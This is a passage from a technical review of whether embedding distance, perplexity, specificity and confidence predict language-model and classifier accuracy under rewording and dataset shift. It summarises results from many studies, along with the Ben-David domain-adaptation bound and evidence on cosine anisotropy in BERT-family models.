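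Another version used 100,000 random sets of weights. Scores moved by up to 10% on the three right-or-wrong benchmarks and up to 3% on CNN/Daily Mail, and the top two models on ANLI swapped places in about half the draws. A movement of 10% is roughly what any right-or-wrong benchmark of this length would produce, even if its questions had nothing in common. For a model that gets a share p of n questions right, random weights of this kind give a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/(n+1)), which is about 0.014 for 1,200 questions and p = 0.5. The highest and lowest scores in 100,000 draws should each lie a little over four standard deviations from the average, a total spread of about 12 points. Two models that swap places half the time are nearly tied. The five-place moves are better evidence that the mix of questions matters, because those weights followed actual patterns of failure.

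### Rewordings and cosine similarity

*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest direct test of distance among rewordings. The researchers used LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral-NeMo to write nine rewordings of each of 11,469 questions from TriviaQA and HotpotQA. They then gave the same two models all 114,690 prompts, originals and rewordings, and measured each rewording's cosine similarity to the original with a small encoder, MiniLM.

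Rewordings closer to the original were more likely to get a correct answer. The paper shows this in a histogram but gives no correlation coefficient, so the strength of the tendency is hard to judge. Some of the tendency may also come from rewordings that change the question's meaning. One original question asks in which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and LLaMA correctly answered Khartoum. The rewording asks for the "geographical location", and LLaMA answered "Sudan's confluence". This was marked wrong, although it is not an unreasonable reply to the new question.

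Razavi and colleagues also tried to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly when it was worded a given way. Four measures of how specific a question's words are, calculated from the words' positions in embedding space, were 48.1% to 51.0% accurate on TriviaQA, no better than chance. Classifiers trained on the models' successes and failures reached about 66%. This suggests that the wording contains some usable information, but the embedding measures, which were calculated without performance data, didn't capture it.

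*PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, reports the correlation between embedding distance and flipped answers at two levels. Across individual pairs of a question and its rewording, the correlation had a size of only 0.09, so distance accounted for less than 1% of the variation in whether the answer flipped. (The paper prints it as −0.09 but describes flips as more common at greater distances.) Across types of rewording, the correlation between average distance and flip rate was 0.89. Rewordings that involved negation had both the largest distances and the highest flip rates, and with so few types to compare, this one extreme could explain much of the correlation. Even if the 0.89 is reliable, it only helps someone choose which kinds of rewording to worry about.

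Embedding distance is a better proxy for performance when it includes the model's answer. *Hallucination-R1* measured the distance between a question and its rewording inside the model, measured it again after appending the model's answer to each, and subtracted the first distance from the second. The difference was mostly positive for rewordings that made the model fail, meaning the answers moved the texts further apart, while harmless rewordings clustered around zero or below. This is useful for diagnosis, but it can't replace running the model because the second distance requires the model's answers. Two conflicting answers would also tend to move the texts apart anyway.

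### How much rewording changes the results

Rewording benchmark questions usually changes a model's average accuracy only a little, but it changes many individual answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They kept only rewordings that passed two automatic checks for equal meaning and turned off random sampling so that answers wouldn't vary by chance. Accuracy averaged over all wordings was typically within 5 points of accuracy on the original, and never more than 7.3 points away. Yet for up to 23% of questions, the result on the original wording differed from the result on most wordings, and for up to 47%, at least two wordings gave different results.

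Rewording questions can change a model's results on many of them while changing its overall score much less, because gains and losses cancel. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wordings and by majority vote, but the result differed on 23% of the questions. Some of these differences are switches between a wrong answer and a refusal to answer, which count as differences on the factual benchmarks. A stronger model, GPT-4.1, got 94.0% of the original GSM8K problems right and 89.7% on average across wordings, and its results conflicted on 15% of the problems.

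Numerical noise can change a model's answer to an identical prompt, but it is too small to explain effects of this size. When Subasic and colleagues ran the same grading instruction five times, agreement was 0.89 on the kappa scale. With reworded instructions, agreement averaged 0.40 across eight kinds of judgement. Human graders given the same rewordings had an agreement of 0.80.

Averages can hide opposite effects on different subjects too. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on questions reworded in controlled ways. With unrestricted rewording, no model's overall accuracy changed by more than 3.81%. But for Gemma 3 12B, switching between active and passive voice lowered accuracy on abstract algebra by nearly 12%, while swapping in synonyms raised accuracy on econometrics by 5.56%. The algebra figure is somewhat uncertain because these subjects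 have only about a hundred questions each, and human reviewers judged only 43% of the voice changes accepted by the paper's automatic filter to be valid.

Other measurements fall in the same range. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), rewording science questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 points. According to Faghih and colleagues, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found significant drops in scores, but the ranking of models stayed largely the same.

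The most famous figure is much larger, but it is now mainly of historical interest. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found that altering only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, changed LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 points. That was the worst case found for an open model of 2023, in prompts that included worked examples.

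Newer and larger models are less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Faghih and colleagues found that consistency improved with size across six Qwen-3 models, and improved again when the models reasoned at length before answering. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) likewise reports less sensitivity in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions, but more in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), frontier models kept 97–99% accuracy on the American law school admission test whether they received no instructions, an expert persona or a strict answer format. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, accuracy was equivalent to within 2 points between every pair of conditions. This experiment varied only the instructions, not the questions. Still, if a model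 scores 97% under two conditions, it can get at most 6% of the questions right under one and wrong under the other.

### Perplexity as a rival predictor

Sclar and colleagues also found that how well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another. If the distance between two wordings comes from a separate encoder, it is the same for every model under test, so it can't predict effects that differ between models.

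Perplexity avoids this problem because the model under test calculates it. For a prompt of T tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, proposed that prompts with low perplexity work better, because the model has probably met similar phrasing in training. Calculating it takes no correct answers, only some sample inputs.

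"Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation" started with a few handwritten prompts for each task and used automatic paraphrasing and translation to expand each set to around a hundred or more. Accuracy varied a lot with the wording. On AG News, a task of sorting news articles by topic, Meta's OPT 175B model scored 40.9% with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?"

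Perplexity predicted these differences very well on AG News, where its correlation with accuracy was −0.77 for OPT 175B. For the same model, the correlation was −0.51 for sorting encyclopedia entries, −0.30 for emotions, −0.20 for a second news collection and −0.04 for judging grammar, and it was slightly positive for film reviews (0.14) and offensive tweets (0.18). Perplexity is therefore a good predictor on some tasks and useless on others, and the results don't show how to tell which in advance.

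Choosing the three prompts with the lowest perplexity beat the average handwritten prompt by 1.8 points with OPT and 2.3 with Bloom, another large model of the time, but did 12.5 points worse on AG News with Bloom. On average, the two models shared 7.1 of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate ones. So perplexity, even though it is measured on the model itself, missed most of what made a prompt suit one model and not the other.

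### Specificity as a rival predictor

A prompt can be familiar and still be hard, so *FamiCom* (2024) combined perplexity with an estimate of the task's complexity. *PROMPT2BOX*, by Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues, focuses on a related property, specificity, which it defines as the number of stated or implied constraints in a prompt. "Write a romantic story" has few constraints. A request for a 500-word story about a romantic adventure between a robot and a person has many more, and fewer possible responses satisfy it. Ordinary embeddings place these two prompts close together because they share a topic.

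Their alternative turns each prompt into a box, with a centre and a width in every dimension. The centre represents what the prompt is about, and a smaller box means a more specific prompt. If a satisfies everything that b asks for and adds further constraints, a's box should lie inside b's. The share of a's box that does so,

p(b | a) = Vol(Box(a) ∩ Box(b)) / Vol(Box(a))

is then close to 1, while p(a | b) is smaller. Cosine similarity can't express this difference because it is the same in both directions. When Bhuiya and colleagues arranged prompts in a hierarchy by ordinary vectors, the deeper of two similar prompts was the more specific one 52.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. With boxes it was 68.3%.

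They also predicted the scores of 17 models on new prompts by averaging the scores of the five nearest prompts. The typical error was 1.829 when the neighbours were chosen at random, 1.606 when they were chosen using vectors and 1.528 using boxes. Comparing against random neighbours exaggerates the gain from both methods. If the random baseline also averages five prompts, predicting each model's overall average would have given an error of about 1.67. Vectors improve on that by only 4%.

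The boxes' advantage comes more from their training data than from their shape. When Bhuiya and colleagues left out the examples that teach which prompts are more specific, boxes and vectors had the same error, 1.561. Adding most of those examples lowered the boxes' error to 1.478, the best result, while adding all of them raised the vectors' error. A vector has no natural way to represent which of two prompts is more demanding, so training it to treat such pairs as similar probably obscures a difference that affects the score.

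Box volume also tracked average scores more closely than prompt length did. Its error around a fitted curve was 45% smaller on one collection and 18% smaller on another. Length is a reasonable baseline because extra constraints take extra words, but Gonen and colleagues found that it barely predicted performance among wordings of the same task. A faithful rewording adds no constraints, so specificity can help explain why one question is harder than a similar one, but not why a model answers one wording of a question correctly and fails on another.

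## Distance between training data and test data as a forecast of accuracy

A company that starts using a model on new material, such as reviews of a new kind of product, usually has plenty of texts but no correct answers to grade the model against. Engineers can measure how far the new texts lie from the training data without those answers, so they often use that distance to forecast accuracy. A well-known theorem relates this distance to accuracy, but it guarantees less than people often assume.

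### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the theorem for classifiers that choose between two labels. They call the training material the source domain and the new material the target domain. For any classifier h in a set H, such as the set of all linear classifiers,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the target error, the share of target texts that h gets wrong. The terms on the right are as follows.

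- ε_S(h) is the source error, the share of source texts that h gets wrong.
- d(S, T) is the divergence between the domains. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of the source texts and some share of the target texts. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those shares that any pair can produce, so it lies between 0 and 2. Calculating it takes no labels, because it depends only on what the classifiers output.
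- λ is the smallest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. If h gets a target text wrong, then either h* also gets it wrong or the two disagree about it. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which they disagree on target texts. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher than their rate of disagreement on source texts. They can disagree on a source text only if one of them is wrong, so that source rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound, since the source and target errors of h* sum to λ.

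For example, if the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 10% and λ is 4%, the target error is at most 19%. It could still be 5% or lower, so accuracy may fall little or not at all even when the divergence is large.

In practice, researchers estimate the divergence by training another classifier to tell source texts from target texts. If it gets a share e of an equal mix wrong, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it separates the domains perfectly. The usual name for this estimate is the proxy A-distance. (Strictly, the bound requires a more flexible separating classifier, built from pairs of classifiers in H.)

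The full theorem also includes a term for sampling error, 4√((2v log(2m) + log(2/α))/m), where m is the number of unlabelled texts from each domain, v is the VC dimension of H, which measures how flexible its classifiers are, and 1 − α is the confidence level. For linear classifiers on embeddings of 768 numbers, v is 769. With 100,000 texts from each domain, this term alone is about 1.7 at 95% confidence, which is more than the maximum possible error rate of 1. With ten million from each, it falls to about 0.2. So for typical embeddings, the theorem gives a reason to expect a link between distance and accuracy but no usable guarantee.

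### Why the last term is invisible without labels

The bound is useful only when λ is small, and nobody can check that without correct answers for the target texts. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the problem with source and target points that alternate along a line. All source points have the label 0 and all target points have the label 1. The classifiers in H output 1 below some threshold and 0 above it.

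With 1,000 source points and 1,000 target points, any stretch of the line contains at most one more point of one kind than of the other, so the half-divergence is only 0.001. Yet any classifier that labels every source point correctly mislabels at least 999 of the 1,000 target points, and λ is 0.999. If the target labels were all 0 instead, the points and the distance between the domains would be the same, but a classifier that always outputs 0 would make no mistakes. No calculation on the unlabelled points can distinguish these two cases. Ben-David and colleagues proved more generally that a small divergence can't guarantee good accuracy for any learning method, even if a single labelling rule applies in both domains.

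"Quiet" is praise in a dishwasher review and a complaint in a loudspeaker review. A classifier that relies on that word can't be right about both, even if the embeddings of the two sets of reviews are very close.

### How to measure the distance between two sets of embeddings

The simplest method is to average the embeddings in each set and measure the Euclidean or cosine distance between the two averages. This ignores how spread out each set is, which several other measures take into account.

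Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel, a similarity score that is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the training set, plus the average within the test set, minus twice the average between the sets. The Fréchet distance treats each set as a normal distribution and compares their averages and spreads. If each embedding is a single number, the distance is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation. For embeddings with more numbers, covariance matrices replace σ.

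Another approach is to find each test text's nearest neighbours in the training data and average the distances to them. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) uses the average cosine distance to the 100 nearest training questions. Unlike the other measures, this gives a separate distance for every test question.

In an invented example where each embedding is a single number, the training texts are at 4 and 6, and the kernel is exp(−(x − y)²/8).

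| Test texts | Difference of averages | Fréchet distance | MMD² | Average distance to nearest training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 0 | 4 | 0.567 | 2 |
| 5 and 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.120 | 1 |

For the test texts at 2 and 8, the average kernel value is 0.803 within the training set, 0.506 within the test set and 0.371 between the two sets, so MMD² is 0.803 + 0.506 − 2 × 0.371 = 0.567. The difference of averages is 0 because both sets have an average of 5. It therefore ranks the texts at 5 and 7 as riskier, while the other three measures rank the texts at 2 and 8 as riskier.

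Some distance measures give the same information. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-written text, uses the Fréchet distance to check the Wasserstein-2 distance. The study assumes normal distributions, for which the Fréchet distance is the square of the Wasserstein-2 distance, so the two always rank datasets in the same order.

### Early tests on text classifiers

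In *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Text Classification via DistanceNet-Bandits*, Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2020) trained small networks to label reviews as positive or negative. They trained on one of 16 kinds of product and film review and tested on another, then compared the accuracies with the distances between kinds, calculated from 200 reviews of each. The strength of the correlation between distance and accuracy was 0.79 for the cosine distance between averages, 0.67 for the Euclidean distance, 0.59 for MMD and 0.39 for CORAL, which compares covariances and ignores the averages.

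Cosine distance tracked accuracy more closely than Euclidean distance, although Euclidean distance best distinguished the kinds of review. Euclidean distance placed two samples of the same kind closer together than samples of different kinds for all 16 kinds, and cosine distance did so for 15.

Guo and colleagues also trained networks to bring source and target embeddings closer together while learning the task. Using a mixture of distance measures raised average accuracy over six source-target pairings from 70.08% to 71.32%. Networks trained on the target reviews averaged about 82%, so reducing the distance recovered only about a tenth of the lost accuracy.

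*Domain Divergences* (Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020), a larger comparison from the same year, contradicts the good result for cosine distance. It tested 12 measures on 130 combinations of training and test data. The correlation between cosine distance and the drop in performance was 0.018 for labelling parts of speech, 0.223 for finding names and −0.012 for judging sentiment. The sentiment data came from five of the same 16 kinds of review.

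Several things could explain the conflict. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues compared individual texts instead of averages and used embeddings from a different model. They also predicted the drop in performance, while Guo and colleagues predicted accuracy, which partly reflects how easy the target reviews are. Five kinds of review make only 20 pairs, so chance could move a correlation by 0.4.

The proxy A-distance was more dependable, with correlations of 0.477, 0.426 and 0.538 on the three tasks. But the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compared word frequencies without using embeddings, did about as well, at 0.407, 0.484 and 0.709. A correlation of 0.5 explains only a quarter of the variation in performance.

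### Confidence as a rival predictor

A classifier normally gives a probability for each possible label, and the highest of these is its confidence. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) proposed using the fall in average confidence from familiar to new data to predict the fall in accuracy. If average confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the simplest version of the method predicts that accuracy will fall by 10 percentage points. Using the fall in confidence rather than confidence itself reduces the effect of overconfidence, because any excess that is the same on both datasets cancels out.

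They tested this on 12 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each measure, they fitted a line relating it to the loss of accuracy on artificially altered images, such as blurred ones. They then used the line to forecast accuracy on naturally different images, including sketches and video frames. Forecasts that assumed no loss of accuracy were wrong by 23 points on average. The average error was 10 points with MMD and 5.0 with the fall in confidence. Using average confidence itself as the forecast gave an average error of 9.2 points, smaller than with the Fréchet distance, MMD or the proxy A-distance.

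Distance predicted accuracy much better when both the fitting and the testing used artificial changes. The Fréchet distance and the fall in confidence then tied, each with an error of 3.9 points, compared with 33 for assuming no loss of accuracy. So distance was closely related to accuracy within one family of changes, but the relationship didn't hold for another. A certain amount of blur and a switch from photographs to sketches might move the embeddings equally far but reduce accuracy by very different amounts.

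All these methods failed on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that its creators chose because a classifier got them wrong. Accuracy was 87 points lower there on average. Forecasts based on the fall in confidence were off by 38.9 points. Those based on average confidence were off by 47.6 points, and those based on dist                                                                                                                                                                                                                                                                                                                                                                                                                                                             were off by even more. Confidence is also computed without the correct answers, so it can't be used to detect mistakes that a classifier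 makes confidently.

### Good rankings with bad accuracy forecasts

A distance can be good at picking out the texts a model will get wrong but poor at forecasting its overall accuracy. Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023) found this in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*. They fine-tuned (further trained) RoBERTa, a BERT-type model, on each of two tasks: judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews and deciding how one sentence relates logically to another (inference). They then tested it on data from different product categories, later years or different kinds of writing.

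For each text, the study measured the average cosine distance to the training texts, using the model's embeddings from before or after fine-tuning. It also tested a combination of three other measures: unfamiliar vocabulary, unfamiliar grammatical patterns and changes in how words are used. A formula fitted only on texts from the original domain then converted each measure into a probability of a correct answer.

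The table shows a ranking score (AUC) and a forecast error for the new data. The AUC is the chance that a text the model gets right ranks above one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The forecast error is a percentage of the error from assuming that accuracy won't change, so anything above 100% is worse than that assumption.

| Measure | AUC, categories | AUC, years | AUC, inference | Error, categories | Error, years | Error, inference |
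|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance before fine-tuning | 0.558 | 0.559 | 0.508 | 93.6% | 91.8% | 107.5% |
| Distance after fine-tuning | 0.822 | 0.834 | 0.683 | 81.9% | 236.7% | 141.9% |
| Vocabulary, grammar and word use | 0.601 | 0.596 | 0.531 | 52.4% | 84.8% | 81.0% |

These results are compatible because a ranking depends only on order. If the formula gives four texts probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70, it forecasts an accuracy of 85%, the average. Subtracting 0.2 from each probability lowers the forecast to 65% but leaves the order unchanged. In a real example from Chang and colleagues, the accuracy of a model trained on telephone conversations fell from 87.9% to 84.1% when it was applied to fiction. Distance after fine-tuning had an AUC of 0.702, but its forecast of the new accuracy was off by 7.2 points. The combined measures had an AUC of 0.532, barely better than chance,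 but their forecast was off by only 0.9 points.

Fine-tuning probably rearranges the embeddings around the task, so a text's position partly reflects how clearly the model can classify it. That would help with ranking. But a change of subject could still move a whole dataset further from the training texts without making it harder to classify, and a formula fitted to the old domain would then wrongly predict a loss of accuracy.

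The percentages make the bad forecasts look worse than they were, because accuracy hardly changed. It fell by an average of 0.20 points across years and 1.83 points across kinds of writing for the inference task. These averages and their spread imply that forecasts based on distance after fine-tuning had a typical error of about 1.4 points for years and 4.9 for inference. A company might tolerate an error of 1.4 points, although assuming no change would have been more accurate.

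Distance from the training data is an imperfect guide to which texts are hard. In *Depth F1*, Seegmiller, Gatto and Preum (2024) removed test texts in stages, starting with those closest to the training data, and scored four classification methods on the rest. One method that retrieves similar labelled examples did much worse on the most distant restaurant and business reviews, while another stayed roughly level. A simple classifier improved slightly on the most distant tenth of a set of film reviews, but Seegmiller and colleagues judged that tenth to be easier than the rest.

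### Similarity to pretraining data

People often assume that a large language model will do better on tasks that resemble its pretraining data, the large collections of text from which it learns to predict the next token. Yauney, Reif and Mimno tested this assumption in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (2023), using two such collections, the Pile and C4, and models of up to about 7 billion parameters. They measured the cosine similarity between each test question and the closest document in the entire collection.

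Across the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of difficult problems, the correlation between this similarity and performance ranged from −0.26 to 0.14, depending on the model and the number of worked examples in the prompt. Within tasks, the questions that the model Pythia-6.9B got right were not consistently closer to the Pile than the ones it got wrong. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, neither similarity to the pretraining data nor similarity to the fine-tuning data predicted which questions a fine-tuned model would get right.

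Different embeddings may explain why this last result seems to conflict with the strong rankings that Chang and colleagues found. Yauney and colleagues used a separate encoder, while the strong rankings came from the embeddings of the fine-tuned model being tested. Distances from RoBERTa before fine-tuning ranked texts only slightly better than chance.

The comparison across tasks could detect only strong correlations, because it covered about 16 tasks, judging from the reported p-values. After correction for the number of tests, only a correlation stronger than about 0.7 would have been significant. One measure based on pairs of adjacent words fell just short, with distances that correlated at −0.67 and −0.64 with the performance of Flan-T5, the best model in the study. The evidence against a moderate relationship is therefore weak for that measure, but the correlations for embedding distance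 were small regardless of the threshold.

Similarity to the training data, measured by word frequencies, predicted performance when Yauney and colleagues kept the task fixed and translated the texts. Pythia did best in English, the main language of its training data, the Pile, and accuracy generally fell as they translated more of each text. But when they changed the task from identifying which forum a post came from to guessing whether someone had posted it before or after noon, accuracy fell to chance in every language, although similarity to the Pile was nearly the same. The posts contained almost no information about the time of day.

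Yauney and colleagues suggested a more direct test, changing the pretraining data to see whether performance also changes. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) did this by selecting documents whose embeddings were close to those of benchmark questions, and scores rose. Selecting documents close to individual questions gave an average score of 62.2, compared with 58.3 for documents close to a single embedding averaged across all the benchmarks. Closer training data can therefore improve performance, even though similarity is little help in predicting which of two different tasks is easier. The gap between the two scores also shows how much information an average embedding can lose.

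Some close matches help only because the training data contain the test question in other words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports a search for such duplicates in the training data of the language model Olmo 3. For two sets of programming problems, searching further down the list of closest texts found duplicates for more of the problems. For some problems, then, a lower-ranked text was a duplicate even though the text with the highest cosine similarity was not.

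### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent evidence for dataset distance comes from *OT on the Map* (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, 2026), which trained classifiers on data from one country and tested them on data from another. It compared each result with that of a classifier trained on data from the test country, to remove differences in how hard the countries' data are. It measured the distance between datasets with optimal transport, which pairs the points in two sets so that the total distance between paired points is as small as possible. In the invented example above, optimal transport pairs 4 with 2 and 6 with 8, for an average distance of 2.

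The table shows the strength of the rank correlation between distance and loss of accuracy. Location embeddings come from GeoCLIP, a model that turns a latitude and longitude into a vector reflecting what photographs taken there look like.

| Distance based on | Flickr photos | Flickr captions | Satellite images | Photos of everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image or text embeddings | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
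| Location embeddings | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Distance on the globe | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Distance between training and test data predicted accuracy well for Flickr photos and much less well for everyday objects. For captions, text embeddings predicted accuracy slightly less well than geographic distance and clearly less well than location embeddings, which don't use the captions.

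Zhang and colleagues also used the distances to choose training data for three target countries, and this always beat choosing countries at random. For Brazil, the method combined neighbours such as Argentina with France and Portugal, because together they covered the Brazilian photos better than the individually closest countries did.

*TabMF* (2026) also reports a positive result, for tables of data instead of text. Across nine tasks, the rank correlation between embedding distance and the average drop in accuracy was 0.933. With so few tasks, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.7, which would still be strong. An older embedding method reached 0.850, but nine tasks are too few to show which method is better.

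User prompts change enough to make forecasts of a language model's accuracy worthwhile. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared 192 pairs of prompt collections and found significant shifts over time, between groups of users and between regions. One of its four measures of shift uses embeddings from the language model under test, because a separate encoder may represent the prompts differently.

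Forecasting accuracy doesn't always require the training data, which many companies keep secret. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) measures the spread of a model's embeddings for a set of questions, and reports a larger spread where the model answered more of them correctly. On one dataset, the spread for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.0893 for groups of questions it got entirely right and 0.0762 for groups it got 30% right. For the 1-billion-parameter version, the figures were 0.1938 and 0.1901, a difference not much larger than the sampling error. The smaller model's spread was also more than twice the larger one's at every level of accuracy, so the raw number can't show which of two models will do better.

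## Why close embeddings can perform differently and distant ones alike

Rewording a question or changing a dataset alters both the text and its embedding, so it can be hard to tell which change affected a model's performance. Nastase and Merlo avoided this problem by comparing different vectors for the same sentence. They found close vectors from RoBERTa that performed very differently, and almost perpendicular vectors that performed alike. Both can happen for simple geometric reasons, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks.

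### Three vectors for the same sentence

Nastase and Merlo used four models from the BERT family (BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Electra). All four are older than ChatGPT and represent each token with 768 numbers. They compared each sentence's average token vector, the vector of its first token (CLS) and the vector of a random token, using 1,000 sentences in each of six languages.

The average and the random token had a high cosine similarity to each other in every model. The CLS vector was close to them only in RoBERTa, and it was almost perpendicular to both in DeBERTa and Electra.

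Nastase and Merlo then trained linear probes on each kind of vector for 216 tasks. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight and bases its answer on the sum. The tasks come from a version of *Holmes*, a 2024 benchmark by Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues that measures how much linguistic information a probe can read from a model's vectors. The table gives the average scores on the 19 tasks about word forms, such as whether "herself" agrees in gender with the person it refers to.

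| Model | Cosine between average and CLS | Average | CLS | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Low | 0.706 | 0.698 | 0.559 |
| RoBERTa | High | 0.667 | 0.339 | 0.521 |
| DeBERTa | Near 0 | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.652 |
| Electra | Near 0 | 0.904 | 0.878 | 0.696 |

Cosine similarity did not predict how closely a model's average and CLS vectors would match in performance. RoBERTa's two vectors are the most similar of any model compared, but their scores differ by far the most. On gender agreement, its average vector scored 0.696 and its CLS vector 0.336. Electra's two vectors are almost perpendicular, but they scored 0.931 (average) and 0.875 (CLS) on the same task.

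Nastase and Merlo say that DeBERTa's two vectors also performed alike, but its CLS vector scored 0.131 lower on word forms and 0.173 lower on syntax. Electra is a better example of distant embeddings performing alike, because its gaps were only 0.026 and 0.045. The random token is a good example of close embeddings performing differently. It was close to the average in all four models but scored about 0.15 to 0.22 lower on word forms.

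Many of the remaining tasks don't show whether distant sentence vectors contain the same information. On recognising names, for instance, all three RoBERTa vectors scored 0.449. Tasks like this are about particular words, so the probe probably used the same word vectors whichever sentence vector the researchers chose.

### What a probe reads and what cosine measures

Embeddings that are far apart can still get the same score from a probe. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. A probe with weights (1, 1) gives the first a score of 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1 and the second a score of 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1.

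Now take (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is

(10 × 10 − 1 × 1) / (√101 × √101) = 99/101 ≈ 0.98

A probe with weights (0, 1) ignores the first coordinate and gives the two vectors scores of 1 and −1. If a positive score means "yes" and a negative one means "no", the probe gives opposite answers even though the vectors' cosine similarity is close to 1.

A probe with weights w gives vectors a and b scores that differ by w · (a − b). Only the part of a − b that lies along w affects this gap, however large the rest is. Cosine similarity is computed without w, and larger coordinates influence it more, whether or not the task depends on them. Distance still limits the gap to at most the length of w times ‖a − b‖, but this limit is loose when the weights are large.

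The same thing can happen to two questions in a router's embedding space. Suppose the first coordinate represents a question's topic and the second represents whether it needs arithmetic. Two tennis questions could lie at (10, 1) and (10, −1), and a model that is bad at arithmetic would fail only one of them. This is a simplification, because real embeddings seldom give a property its own coordinate.

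### Dominant dimensions and narrow cones

The first coordinate in the second example contributes 100/101 of the cosine, about 0.99, although it is the same for both vectors. Real models have coordinates like this. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured them by splitting the cosine of two vectors u and v into one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), and averaging each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles. In the eleventh layer of XLNet, another language model, the average cosine was 0.981, and one of the 768 coordinates contributed 99.6% of it. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average was 0.885, and three coordinates contributed 97%. For Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the average was 0.130, and no coordinate contributed more than about 3%.

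An embedding space is anisotropic when its vectors point in some directions more than others. Researchers often measure this by the average cosine similarity between random pairs of them. A high average means the vectors lie in a narrow cone. At a cosine of 0.99, for example, the angle between two vectors is only about 8 degrees.

A large coordinate that has the same value for every token adds nearly the same amount to every cosine, so it does little harm to rankings, but one that varies a lot can determine which tokens look similar. To see which was happening, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the most influential coordinate and recalculated the cosines. The new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variation in the old ones in XLNet's last layer and 4.6% in BERT's eleventh, so cosine similarity in those layers depended almost entirely on one coordinate.

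The models didn't rely mainly on that number, so it shouldn't dominate the comparison. When the researchers set individual coordinates to zero and measured the change in the models' word predictions, the coordinates that most influenced cosine were not the ones that most influenced predictions, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. The dominant coordinates tended to track a token's position in the text and whether it was punctuation.

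This matters for the RoBERTa result because the model Nastase and Merlo call RoBERTa is its multilingual version, XLM-RoBERTa. Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, averaged the token vectors in its output layer and found a mean cosine of 0.99 between random sentences, of which two coordinates contributed 0.98. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*, measured individual tokens instead and found an average of 0.96 for English, with about 90% of it from one coordinate.

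Two unrelated sentences in this model therefore have a cosine similarity close to 1. The high cosine between a sentence's average vector and its CLS vector shows little more than that they share the dominant coordinates. The two vectors would be meaningfully close only if they were much closer to each other than to the vectors of other sentences.

A narrow cone doesn't always come from a few coordinates. Rajaee and Pilehvar found an average cosine of 0.24 between random English tokens in multilingual BERT, and the largest coordinate contributed only about 4% of that average.

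### Correcting the geometry

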